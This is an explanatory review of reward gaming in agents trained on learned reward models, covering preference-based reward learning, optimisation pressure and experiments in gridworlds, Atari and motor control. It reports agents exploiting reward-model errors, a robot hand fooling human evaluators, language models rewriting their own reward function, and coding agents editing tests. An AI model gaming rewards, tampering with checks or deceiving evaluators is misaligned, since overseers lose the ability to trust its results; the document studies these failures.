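# Reward gaming under learned reward models, and whether it depends on scale

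## Learned reward models and how an agent can game them

Reward gaming occurs when a reinforcement learning agent gets a high reward through behaviour that the reward function wrongly scores as good. Some reward functions are rules written by an engineer, such as the score of a video game. Others are neural networks trained on human judgements of an agent's behaviour, called reward models. Reward models make it possible to train agents on tasks whose goal nobody can state as a formula. But they contain errors, as trained networks generally do, and reinforcement learning favours whatever behaviour scores highest, even when the score is wrong.

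In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) asked whether agents would game learned reward models in practice, and cited several early successes as signs that they need not. An obvious objection is that these agents were small and briefly trained, so the successes may show only that the reward models had faced little optimization pressure.

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment over a sequence of time steps. At each step, it receives an observation, such as a screen image or the joint angles of a simulated robot, and its policy chooses an action. A reward function then assigns a number to the step, and this reward is the only way the designers' wishes enter the process. The training algorithm changes the policy to increase the total reward over an episode. It usually discounts later rewards, multiplying each one by a factor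 slightly below 1 for every step of delay.

The standard example of reward gaming comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). CoastRunners is a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around it. OpenAI's agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. The game score is a programmed reward, computed by fixed rules rather than a learned model. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling, and that hope is a large part of the argument for learning the reward from people.

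### From comparisons to a reward

A person cannot score every step of a training run that lasts hundreds or thousands of hours. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to judge less than 1% of the agent's behaviour and trained a network, the reward model, to predict the rest. Three processes run at the same time. The policy acts in the environment, and a standard algorithm trains it on the predicted reward. The system picks pairs of one- to two-second clips from that behaviour and shows them to a person, who marks one as better, calls them equally good, or declines to compare them. The reward model trains on all the judgements so far.

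These judgements are comparisons, but the agent needs a number for each step. The link is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns pairwise choices into scores. Write R(A) for the sum of the predicted rewards over clip A. The formula is then

P(a person prefers A to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

If the summed rewards are 2 and 1, this gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or a 73% chance that the person prefers the first clip. The training penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the person picked the first clip and 1.31 if they picked the second. Lowering the total penalty over all comparisons raises the reward of what people preferred relative to what they rejected. Christiano and colleagues liken the result to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often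 one beats the other. They also allowed for careless answers by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which would lower the 73% to 71%.

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two summed rewards. Sums of 102 and 101 give the same 73% as sums of 2 and 1. The comparisons therefore don't determine the overall level of the reward, and Christiano and colleagues had to normalise the model's output to a mean of zero and a constant spread. More importantly for gaming, the comparisons constrain the model only on the kinds of behaviour that appear in them. Its output on any other behaviour depends on how the network happens to generalise.

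A gridworld, a board of square cells on which an agent moves one cell at a time, can illustrate the consequence. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of them, none larger than ten cells by ten, for studying failures of this sort. In a hypothetical gridworld, the true reward, which measures what the designers want, is 1 for entering a goal cell and 0 for any other cell. Entering the goal ends the episode. The agent trains on a proxy reward from a reward model, which scores the goal correctly but wrongly gives 0.1 per step in a far corner that no labelled clip showed. Walking to the goal earns a proxy reward of 1, while standing in the corner for 50 steps earns a proxy reward of 5 and a true reward of 0. If the agent wanders into the corner at some point, a training method that reliably raises the proxy reward will leave it there.

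One new label can repair this. Suppose a person sees ten steps in the corner next to ten steps on ordinary floor. The model's sums are 1 and 0, so it predicts a 73% preference for the corner, and the person marks the clips as equally good. For that answer the penalty is smallest when the prediction is 50%, which requires equal sums, and training therefore brings the corner down to 0, the value of the floor. (The repair is exact if the model keeps a separate number for each cell. A neural network would spread it over similar cells, for better or worse.)

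A label that corrects the error exists only if the agent has visited the corner and someone has then asked for feedback on that visit. Online feedback makes this likely because it collects new labels on the agent's current behaviour during training. A frozen reward model gets no new feedback while the policy trains against it, so its error remains.

### Gaming and tampering

The agent in the corner is gaming the reward model because it benefits from a false score without touching the model. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. Leike and colleagues list the parts of that process that an agent might reach: the feedback, the observation that the reward model reads, the code, and the machine register that holds the reward. Their example is Super Mario World, where a player can execute arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory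 give itself a higher score. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) explicitly exclude gaming from their definition of tampering.

The distinction matters in practice because the two problems need different fixes. A more accurate reward model removes opportunities for gaming, but it doesn't stop an agent that can overwrite the model's output. To prevent that, engineers have to protect the software, the hardware and the feedback channel.

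The boundary between gaming and tampering has moved over time, as two of the 2017 gridworlds show. In the first, a boat should sail clockwise round a track and gets a reward of 3 whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. Stepping back and forth on one tile gives as much reward as sailing a lap. In the second, an agent waters tomatoes and gets a reward for each tomato that looks watered, but it can also walk into a bucket that makes every tomato look watered to it. In 2017 Leike and colleagues counted both as gaming. Under the definitions of 2018 and 2019, the bucket is tampering because it corrupts the information that the reward function receives, while the boat is still clearly gaming.

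A more recent agent has repeated the boat's trick. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models text versions of these gridworlds with prompts that did not name the task, and GPT-5-mini settled into stepping on and off a single arrow tile.

A modern case of tampering comes from a 2024 experiment reviewed in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). Researchers trained language models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks. In under 1% of cases, the models went on to rewrite their own reward function in tasks they had not trained on. The review adds that such a curriculum is artificial and may not arise naturally.

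The wider term, "reward hacking", has no settled meaning. In the 2018 paper it covers both gaming and tampering, but many later papers use it for gaming alone. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines it as optimising an imperfect proxy reward with poor results on the true reward. Another version of that paper is titled *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines it as an action's proxy reward far exceeding its true reward. However, *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for reward-hacking detection methods, also counts overwriting a grading function as reward hacking.

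*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language model evaluation, sensibly warns against pooling these distinct mechanisms into one rate. For example, a coding agent that edits the tests meant to check its work is evidence about tampering with a programmed reward, but only indirect evidence about whether agents game learned reward models.

### Adversarial inputs

The false score in the corner came from a gap in the labels, but neural networks can also fail on adversarial inputs, which are inputs found by search or training that make a network give a badly wrong output. In the familiar case, an image classifier mislabels a photograph after changes too small for a person to notice. A reward model is a neural network, so it presumably has adversarial inputs too. OpenAI warned in 2016 that such inputs could give a learned reward function "unnatural" regions of high reward that match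 no reasonable goal in the world. In 2018, Leike and colleagues named adversarial inputs as one potential source of gaming.

An agent has less freedom to fool a reward model than the attacker has in most research on adversarial inputs, where the attacker can choose any input and change each pixel of an image independently. The reward model's inputs are observations of the environment, and the agent must bring about the ones that fool it through its own actions. On a ten-by-ten board where only the agent moves, there are at most 100 different observations. If none of them fools the reward model, the agent can't learn to fool it, however long it trains. In the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the reward was a function of the preceding four observations, so an agent would have to steer the game into four observations that together trigger an error.

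This protection weakens as environments grow richer. The 2018 paper acknowledges that in a complex enough environment, an agent might work out how to craft adversarial inputs. Language models are close to the limiting case, because the policy writes the text that the reward model scores. In principle, the policy can produce any string an attacker could, although training still has to find it.

### Optimisation pressure

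A flaw in the reward model does harm only if training reaches it. Optimisation pressure is how hard training, or some other search, pushes the proxy reward up. The plainest measures are the number of training steps and the number of samples searched. For language models, researchers also measure how far the policy has moved from where it started, and the usual yardstick is the KL divergence between the trained policy π and the starting policy π₀:

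KL = the average of log [π(y) / π₀(y)] over outputs y drawn from π

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a way to interpret its size. Suppose the new policy draws outputs from the old one until one falls in a chosen set. The KL divergence is then the negative logarithm of the probability that a single draw falls in that set. At one nat, about 37% of the old policy's outputs fall in the set, and at ten nats, about one in 22,000 do.

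The simplest way to apply pressure involves no training of the policy at all. Best-of-n means drawing n outputs from the starting policy and keeping the one that the reward model scores highest. Its KL divergence from the starting policy has a short formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the starting policy can be derived using u, the fraction of the starting policy's outputs that score below a given output. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1, and for the best of n draws it has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log n + (n − 1) log u under that density. Since the average of log u is −1/n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 nats at n = 10 and 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. Because it grows logarithmically, reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples, and OpenAI therefore recommends best-of-n only for small amounts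 of optimisation.

The derivation assumes that the n draws are all different. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that the formula is in general an upper bound on the true divergence. For example, if a model has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is nearly exact for long texts, because each particular text is so improbable that repeats are rare.

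A more serious limitation is that the same KL can reflect different amounts of optimisation pressure. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n to make the same progress, and they advise against using KL to compare different methods. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without adding pressure, while a small, well-aimed change can add substantial pressure with little KL. Within a single method, KL works well as a scale for locating overoptimisation, the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls.

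### The claim of 2018

Leike and colleagues write that reward gaming can be solved in principle by improving the reward model. They say it is arguably one of the biggest open questions whether it can also be overcome in practice, and call this "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". But they add that a few examples from the literature indicate that "reward gaming can be avoided in practice". In these examples, reinforcement learning from a learned reward function succeeded in gridworlds, Atari games, and continuous motor control, where the agent moves the joints of a simulated body.

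A few genuine cases are enough to show that gaming can be avoided, but not that it will still be avoided as the agent, the task or the training grows, and the paper does not claim that it will. It treats scaling reward models to harder tasks as an open problem, and it reproduces an Atari run in which an agent gamed a frozen reward model.

An agent may perform well because the reward model has no error the agent can reach, or because training ended before the agent found one, so good performance does not prove safety. In the gridworld, runs with and without the faulty corner look the same until the agent first visits that corner.

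"Scale" can refer to three separate quantities. One is the amount of optimisation, measured in steps, samples or distance from the starting policy. In the gridworld, this determines whether the agent ever finds the corner.

Another factor is the agent's ability, which includes the size of its network, its learning algorithm and how far ahead it plans. Suppose the goal and the corner are equally far away. With a discount factor of 0.9, 50 steps in the corner are worth 0.995, just less than the 1 for the goal, so the best policy is to go to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same stay is worth about 3.95, so the best policy is to go to the corner, even though the reward model has not changed. Greater ability need not always lead to more gaming. Leike and colleagues expected more capable agents to be more likely to produce surprising unintended behaviour, but thought they might also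 be better at avoiding unsafe states.

The remaining quantities are the reward model's size and the amount of data it is trained on. Increasing either should help, since more labels cover more cases and a larger network can fit the labels more closely.

Large training projects tend to increase all of these together, which makes their results hard to interpret. If a bigger run shows no gaming, its reward model may have improved enough to keep pace with a stronger agent. Separating the effects requires changing one quantity while holding the others fixed. Gao and colleagues did this for language models. They varied the reward model from 3 million to 3 billion parameters with a policy of fixed size, then varied the number of labels, and then compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters using the same reward model.

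## The early successes in gridworlds, Atari games and motor control

Four papers from 2016 to 2018 support the claim that agents need not game a learned reward. Two trained the reward model on comparisons between short clips of behaviour. The other two trained it to distinguish examples of success from the agent's current behaviour.

### Comparisons in motor control and Atari

Christiano and colleagues tried their method on eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In five, a jointed body has to travel to the right. In the other three, it has to reach a target or keep one or two pendulums upright. Each task comes with a programmed reward, which the experimenters hid from the agent and used as the true reward when scoring the results. They also stopped episodes from ending when the robot fell over, since the agent could have learned from an early ending that falling is bad.

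With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched agents trained directly on the true reward. The experimenters also ran the method with a synthetic annotator, a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward was also high for behaviour that usually leads to reward later. Human labels were between half as efficient and equally efficient as synthetic ones, except on Ant, a walking robot, where they did better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

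A reward model has little to learn in these tasks because every programmed reward is a polynomial of degree two or less in the network's inputs. Christiano and colleagues say that a simpler method would have been enough for these tasks alone.

Results on the seven Atari games were more mixed. The reward model worked from screen images with the score blacked out. People made 5,500 comparisons per game, and the agent trained for 50 million steps. With synthetic labels, the agent matched or came close to the performance of one trained on the true reward in BeamRider and Pong. It approached that level more slowly in Seaquest and Q\*bert, and never reached it in Space Invaders or Breakout. On most games, human labels did about as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse, and 5,500 human labels often gave results similar to those from about 3,300 synthetic ones. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on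 human labels failed to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge. In Enduro, a driving game, training on human labels worked better than training on the game score. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, but the annotators tended to reward any progress towards overtaking.

These experiments were small even by the standards of the time. According to a footnote, one Atari run took about a day and cost roughly $25 on a machine with 16 processors and a single Nvidia K80 graphics card. Five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage added about $36. The reward model averaged the predictions of three networks, whose layer sizes imply at most about 220,000 weights each. The smallest reward model that Gao and colleagues later tested on language models was more than ten times as large as any one of these networks.

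Christiano and colleagues also trained three behaviours that had no programmed reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, and another robot learned to run on one leg from 800, each in under an hour of human time. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to keep level with the cars around it, although changes in the background disrupted this behaviour. The researchers gave all this feedback themselves and judged the results by watching the agents.

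### Nine Atari games with demonstrations

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues added demonstrations to the comparisons. They kept six of the earlier games and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, in which an agent makes little progress by exploring without help. An expert game tester had recorded three to nine episodes of each game. The agent first learned to imitate these recordings and then trained for 50 million steps on the learned reward.

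The experimenters compared four label budgets, from 1,133 to 6,800 comparisons. At their assumed labelling rate, the largest would take a person about nine hours. It covers at most 340,000 steps, under 1% of the agent's experience. The method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games according to the abstract, but in every game except Private Eye according to the main text.

The table gives average game scores for agents with the largest budget of synthetic labels. These agents also had 1,000 automatic labels marking the tester's clips as better than clips of the agent's early play.

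| Game | Tester | Agent trained on learned reward | Agent trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

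Ibarz and colleagues claim superhuman play in Pong and Enduro, but their comparison is with one human tester, who was poor at both games. The average Breakout score also beat the tester's, but scores varied widely between runs, and the paper does not count that game as superhuman. Agents trained on the learned reward scored higher than agents trained on the true reward in Pong and Private Eye, and lower in the other games, by a factor of about 25 in Seaquest. This comparison puts the learned-reward agents at some disadvantage, because the other agents saw the true reward at every step.

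A synthetic annotator produced most of the labels in this study. Contractors labelled clips for one of the setups. Their labels led to clearly worse play than synthetic labels in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and to better play only in Beamrider.

In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the learned reward sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to miss the ball and collect an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, the game score does not penalise death, but the contractors marked down clips in which the character died, and the agent became passive. That game was also unusually sensitive to labelling mistakes, which the contractors made 5% to 10% of the time.

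### Imitation with a discriminator

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, a method that trains an agent to imitate recordings of an expert, without human feedback. In the experiments, the expert was a policy already trained on the task's true reward. A discriminator network learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's, while the agent learns to make its behaviour harder to distinguish. Training alternates between one update to the discriminator and one to the agent.

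*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* tested its method, GAIL, on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid walk. On most of the harder tasks, the agent almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, however few recordings of the expert it had. On the humanoid task, it matched the expert. The agent needed about as much interaction with the environment as the experts had needed to learn from the true reward.

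GAIL is nevertheless weak evidence that a learned reward function can withstand optimisation, because a successful run removes the information from the reward. Let D be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state came from the agent. The agent's reward is −log D, so it earns more by resembling the expert. If the agent produces that state and action with frequency p and the expert with frequency q, the best value of D is the one that maximises

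p log D + q log(1 − D)

Setting the derivative, p/D − q/(1 − D), to zero gives D = p/(p + q). The reward is 1.39 (D = 0.25) for something the expert does three times as often as the agent, and 0.29 (D = 0.75) for something the agent does three times as often as the expert. Once the agent behaves exactly like the expert, D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69 for everything either of them does. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also describes this end point, where the discriminator is forced to output 0.5 in all cases.

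A new agent trained on that final discriminator would learn nothing from it, because good and bad behaviour would earn the same reward. In situations that neither the agent nor the expert visits, p and q are both zero and the formula doesn't determine a value. In practice, training stops short of this ideal and leaves some information in the discriminator. But the original agent's success doesn't show that the discriminator would be a sound reward function for training another one. Ho and Ermon wanted to extract a policy directly from data, without first recovering the expert's reward.

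GAIL also corrects its own errors to some degree. Suppose the discriminator gives too high a reward to some odd movement and the agent starts repeating it. The agent's frequency p then rises above the expert's q, and the next updates lower the reward for that movement without anyone having to notice the problem. This works only while the discriminator keeps training, and only for differences it can detect.

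### Instructions in a gridworld

*Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) introduced AGILE, which adapts GAIL to agents that follow instructions. The agent moves around a five-by-five board, picking up and dropping coloured blocks. Each episode has an instruction, such as to put a red circle directly above a blue square. The reward model uses the instruction and a picture of the board to estimate the probability that the board satisfies the instruction. At each step the agent gets a reward of 1 if the estimate exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

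As in GAIL, the reward model is a discriminator that trains alongside the policy. Its positive examples come from a fixed set of instructions paired with correct boards. Its negative examples are boards the agent has recently produced, which are assumed to be wrong.

That assumption fails as the agent improves. A competent agent produces many correct boards, and the discriminator then learns to reject them, which makes the agent worse. To prevent this, Bahdanau and colleagues ranked the agent's boards by the discriminator's estimate and discarded the top of the list as probable successes. In the best setting, they discarded 75% of the boards and used the rest as negative examples.

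In principle, the agent could find a wrong board that the discriminator rated highly. This rule would then keep that board out of the negative examples as a probable success, so training would not correct the error. Results on the main task suggest that this did not happen much. That task has 990 possible instructions about the relative positions of objects, and its designers had programmed a true reward for comparison. After 500 million steps, ten times the length of the Atari runs, the agent succeeded in 99.5% of episodes. The best agent trained on the true reward, with an extra prediction task to help it learn, reached 99.9%. The reward model's agreement with the true reward peaked at 99.5%. The agent also did as well on instructions held out of training as on the rest.

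The reward model needed far more examples than the number of labels collected in the comparison studies. The best results took about 130,000 program-generated correct boards. With 8,000, the agent succeeded about 60% of the time. The reward model was also inaccurate at first, with a false positive rate of 20% to 50% during the first 20 million steps. Bahdanau and colleagues suspect that these errors helped by giving the agent easier targets before the reward model became strict.

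With less discarding, the agent learned faster at first, but its success rate began to fall after 100 to 200 million steps, as the reward model produced more and more false positives. If every run had stopped at 100 million steps, one of the settings with less discarding would probably have looked best.

A second task asked for shapes, such as a line or a circle of blocks. The experimenters did not program a reward, to imitate a case where nobody can write one. They trained with ten random seeds for 100 million steps and chose the agent and reward model with the highest modelled reward. They inspected the final boards of 200 episodes by hand and found the right shape in 58% of them. The rate was 92% with four blocks on the board, but 24% with eight, where four blocks of another colour got in the way.

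### Whether gaming would have been visible

All of these tasks had a true reward except the three behaviours that Christiano and colleagues invented and the block shapes in AGILE. If an agent's true score is close to that of an agent trained on the true reward, it can't have seriously gamed the learned reward. Agents passed this test on the eight MuJoCo tasks, Pong and AGILE's main task.

Ibarz and colleagues list four possible causes of a low true score: the reward model fits the labels badly, the agent fails to maximise the learned reward, the annotator makes mistakes, or the annotator wants something other than the game score. Gaming would show up as a high learned reward alongside a low true reward, so detecting it requires both numbers. Christiano and colleagues plotted only the true reward, so their results don't show whether the agents in Space Invaders and Breakout were exploiting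 errors in the reward model or playing badly for another reason.

Ibarz and colleagues compared the learned reward with the game score on the behaviour of trained agents. With synthetic labels, the learned reward generally tracked the score well, especially when added up over 1,000 steps. With human labels, it did not in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. They also saw temporary overoptimisation during ordinary training, when the game score dropped while the learned reward rose, particularly if the labels contained mistakes.

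Ibarz and colleagues conclude that persistent reward hacking occurred only when the preference feedback was frozen, but this depends on what counts as hacking. In Pong, the agent dropped the ball to get an easy hit, which earned a high learned reward but lost points. This happened with people labelling clips throughout training. Ibarz and colleagues attribute it to a mismatch between what the contractors taught and what the game rewards. That is a fair description of the cause, but the behaviour still meets the definition of gaming. The contractors are also unlikely to have wanted it if they had the same instructions as in the 2017 study, which described letting the ball past the paddle as bad.

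Synthetic labels also rule out one route to gaming. They are computed from the true reward, so behaviour that only looks good on screen cannot affect them. Such behaviour can fool a human annotator, and the reward model would then learn the annotator's error. Experiments with synthetic labels therefore test whether a network can generalise from a few thousand correct comparisons, but not whether people would have given correct ones.

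There is much less evidence from human labels. Christiano and colleagues averaged three or five runs for each result with synthetic labels, but made only one run per task with human labels. If a third of the human-label runs on a task ended in gaming, a single run would have a two-in-three chance of not showing it.

For the tasks without a true reward, the evidence of success depends on human inspection. A person can reliably judge a finished block shape, so the 58% figure is trustworthy. However, Bahdanau and colleagues don't report the reward model's scores for the failed boards. If the model scored them as correct, the agent was gaming it; otherwise, the agent was merely stuck. They describe the agent as heading for the right shape and getting blocked, which suggests it was stuck. The backflips are weaker evidence because the same people supplied the labels and judged the outcome, so an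 error in what they noticed would affect both.

A game score can itself reward the wrong thing, as it did in CoastRunners. An agent that exploited a flaw in an Atari score would have counted as a success in these studies.

### Reward models that kept changing

In all four papers, the reward model continued to learn while the policy trained, although Bahdanau and colleagues also made one fine-tuning run with a frozen reward model after the main training. GAIL's discriminator was updated before every policy update. In AGILE, one process trained the discriminator while fifteen others trained the policy. In both methods, the agent's latest behaviour automatically became training data, so a reward model that gave too much reward to a new behaviour would soon be trained on many examples of it labelled as negative.

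In the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, an annotator compared 500 pairs of clips from an untrained policy at the start and another 5,000 pairs during training. The reward model learned only from the latest 3,000 comparisons, so old labels dropped out as the agent's behaviour changed. The system selected the clips on which the reward model's three networks disagreed most. Ibarz and colleagues kept all their labels and picked clips at random. They divided training into 500 rounds of 100,000 steps and retrained the reward model after each round.

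New labels became scarcer as training went on. By Ibarz and colleagues' formula for the largest budget, the annotator labelled about 52 pairs of clips per round at the beginning and about five at the end. If a new exploit filled 10% of the agent's play, the chance that at least one of the ten clips in five pairs showed it would be about 65% per round. If it filled 1%, the chance would be about 10%, and the exploit might go unlabelled for many rounds. This fits their account, in which annotators can correct an exploit once it features significantly in the agent's behaviour. When people did the labelling, new labels came only about every twelve rounds, so the agent could pursue an error for over a million steps before anyone could correct it.

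The successes therefore show that a reward model can stay accurate enough to train an agent on these tasks when it is continually updated with data on the agent's current behavior, but not that it would stay accurate without those updates.

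## Small-scale experiments in which the reward model was gamed

Agents also gamed learned reward models in small-scale experiments, sometimes in the same papers that reported the successes. In most of these cases, the reward model no longer received labels on the agent's current behaviour.

### Labels collected only at the start

Christiano and colleagues repeated their experiments with all the comparisons taken from the start of training, when the policy still acted at random. The synthetic annotator supplied 700 labels per MuJoCo task and about 5,000 per Atari game. The reward model had about as many labels as before, but none on later behaviour.

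The agents performed poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

Early play probably explains this. A paddle that moves at random misses most balls, so the early clips show many lost points and few won ones. Comparing them teaches the reward model that missing is bad, but very little about scoring. An agent that never misses then has almost no learned reward left to gain. Under the game's own rules, an endless rally is worth 0, while a good agent finishes about 20 points ahead. Christiano and colleagues explain more generally that the situations an agent encounters change as it learns, so a reward model fitted to early behaviour captures only part of the true reward.

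This is a mild form of gaming, since keeping the ball in play is better than missing it. The reward model presumably erred by scoring a rally about as highly as a win.

### A frozen reward model in nine Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues ran a harder test, using reward models that had received labels throughout training. For each of their nine games, they froze the reward model from the most successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps. This should have made learning easier, because the new agent had a finished reward model from the first step.

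The new agents did not do significantly better than agents trained with online feedback in any game, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three games, the predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed, a clear sign of gaming. The published curves show one run per game. Ibarz and colleagues describe no such collapse in the other six games (Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert and Seaquest), only the lack of a significant improvement.

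The three failures were in the three games that the experimenters had added because they are hard to explore. If three of the nine games were picked at random, the chance of picking these three would be 1 in 84. One likely reason for the failures is that points are rare in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Most pairs of clips from these games contain no points, so the synthetic annotator marks the two clips as equal and the reward model learns little from them.

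Ibarz and colleagues also blame imprecise timing. The reward model learns from comparisons of 25-step clips, which depend only on each clip's total reward. If an item is worth 1 point, the model could assign the whole point to the step on which the character picks it up, or 0.1 to each of the last ten steps of the approach. A clip that shows the full approach adds up to 1 in both cases. But under the second reward, a character can keep collecting reward by repeatedly walking towards the item and retreating, without ever picking it up. Clips that end partway through the approach would expose the error, if the labels included enough of them.

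The frozen runs weaken the objection that the early agents faced too little optimisation pressure. In these three games, 50 million steps were evidently enough for an agent to find serious errors in a frozen reward model. The original agents also trained for 50 million steps, but their scores did not collapse. The online labels are therefore a likelier explanation for their success than a shortage of training. In the other six games, the frozen model may have had no error within the agent's reach, or the agent may have needed more than 50 million steps to find one.

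Ibarz and colleagues concluded that gaming persisted only when the feedback was frozen. Besides the Pong agents that missed the ball, another observation in their paper casts doubt on this. The human annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, but this preference created "reward pits" that trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour instead of encouraging exploration.

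In Seaquest, the player's submarine has to surface for air, and the agents never learned to do so. The small penalty for ending a game was less than the reward they gained from the extra time spent shooting. The labels also did not show how much more the game rewards bringing divers to the surface than shooting enemies, because a comparison records which clip is better but not by how much. A choice between rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as a choice between 10 and 100. New labels of the same kind do not easily correct errors like these.

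### A robot hand that fooled its judge

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the method of Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it was grasping the object. The human evaluators saw a flat image and could not judge depth well enough to notice.

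In the Atari games, the reward model failed to match the judgements its annotator would have made. In the grasping task, the annotator was wrong, so even a perfect model of the annotator's judgements would have repeated the mistake. Suppose evaluators can't tell the real grasp from the fake one and choose each half the time. An accurate reward model then gives both the same reward, and the agent learns whichever is easier, probably the fake. Collecting more labels only strengthens the evidence that the two deserve equal reward. The 2018 claim that better reward models can in principle solve gaming is therefore true only if "better" includes better judgements from people.

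OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth. The post describes only this case and does not report how often such behaviour occurred. The case is close to tampering because the hand blocks the evaluators' view, but the camera worked as intended and the evaluators drew the wrong conclusion from its picture.

### Training a second agent on a learned reward

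The frozen-model test took up only half a page of the Atari paper. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues studied what makes such failures more or less severe. They call the agent that trains alongside the reward model the sampler, and a new agent trained on the frozen reward model the relearner.

The main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that must run forwards. A synthetic annotator made 2,000 comparisons, 40 in each of 50 rounds. The experimenters varied how long the sampler trained between rounds, with total budgets of up to 8 million steps, but kept the number of comparisons fixed. For each budget, they trained ten reward models and five relearners on each.

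Longer training improved the samplers but made the relearners worse. With 1 million total steps, the sampler trained for 20,000 steps between rounds, so the labels covered poor, middling and good running. With 8 million, it trained for 160,000 steps between rounds, and most of the labels compared one good run with another. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model then fitted good running closely but gave poor guidance to an untrained agent. If they are right, a more successful sampler can produce a less useful reward model, because it provides fewer examples of the mistakes that the reward model needs to be trained on.

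Low true returns do not prove that the relearners were gaming the reward, because a reward model that gives a beginner no useful guidance would also produce them. The cause is clearer in a second experiment, on a board of 20 by 20 cells with a wall across the middle and a gap two cells wide. The agent earns true reward by staying in the inside half. The samplers spent most of their time in that half, so the labels rarely covered the outside half, and the reward networks sometimes gave outside cells a higher reward than any inside cell.

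The experimenters calculated a near-optimal policy for the learned reward directly instead of training the relearner by trial and error, so the relearner could head for a falsely high reward without first finding it by chance. With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. With the average of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. Averaging helps because the networks tend to make different errors where they have no data. If one network gives an outside cell a false reward of 15 and the other four give it 0, the average is 3, well below a genuine reward of 10. The samplers performed about the same with five networks as with one, so measuring only their performance would not have revealed the difference.

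On a ten-by-ten board with a single goal, however, relearners did not become significantly worse as the training budget grew, even though the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards increased after 400,000 steps. EPIC measures how far apart two reward functions are, ignoring differences in scale and some other differences that leave the best behaviour unchanged.

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a gridworld reward model that gave distorted values after the experimenters added a second goal, but still produced a good policy. In another altered gridworld, the same kind of error would have sent the agent to an object that destroys the goal, giving a true return of 0. An error matters only if it changes which behaviour earns the most reward, which depends on the environment as well as the reward model.

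Leike and colleagues counted the option of swapping in a more capable agent among the advantages of reward modelling, but a reward model that works only for the agent it was trained with would need further training for each new one. McKinney and colleagues accept that failures of retraining do not matter to engineers who need only a passable policy in exactly the training environment. Those engineers can keep the first agent and discard the reward model, though McKinney and colleagues add that the method then amounts to learning a policy, with the reward function as an aid.

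### Reward models that learn the wrong features

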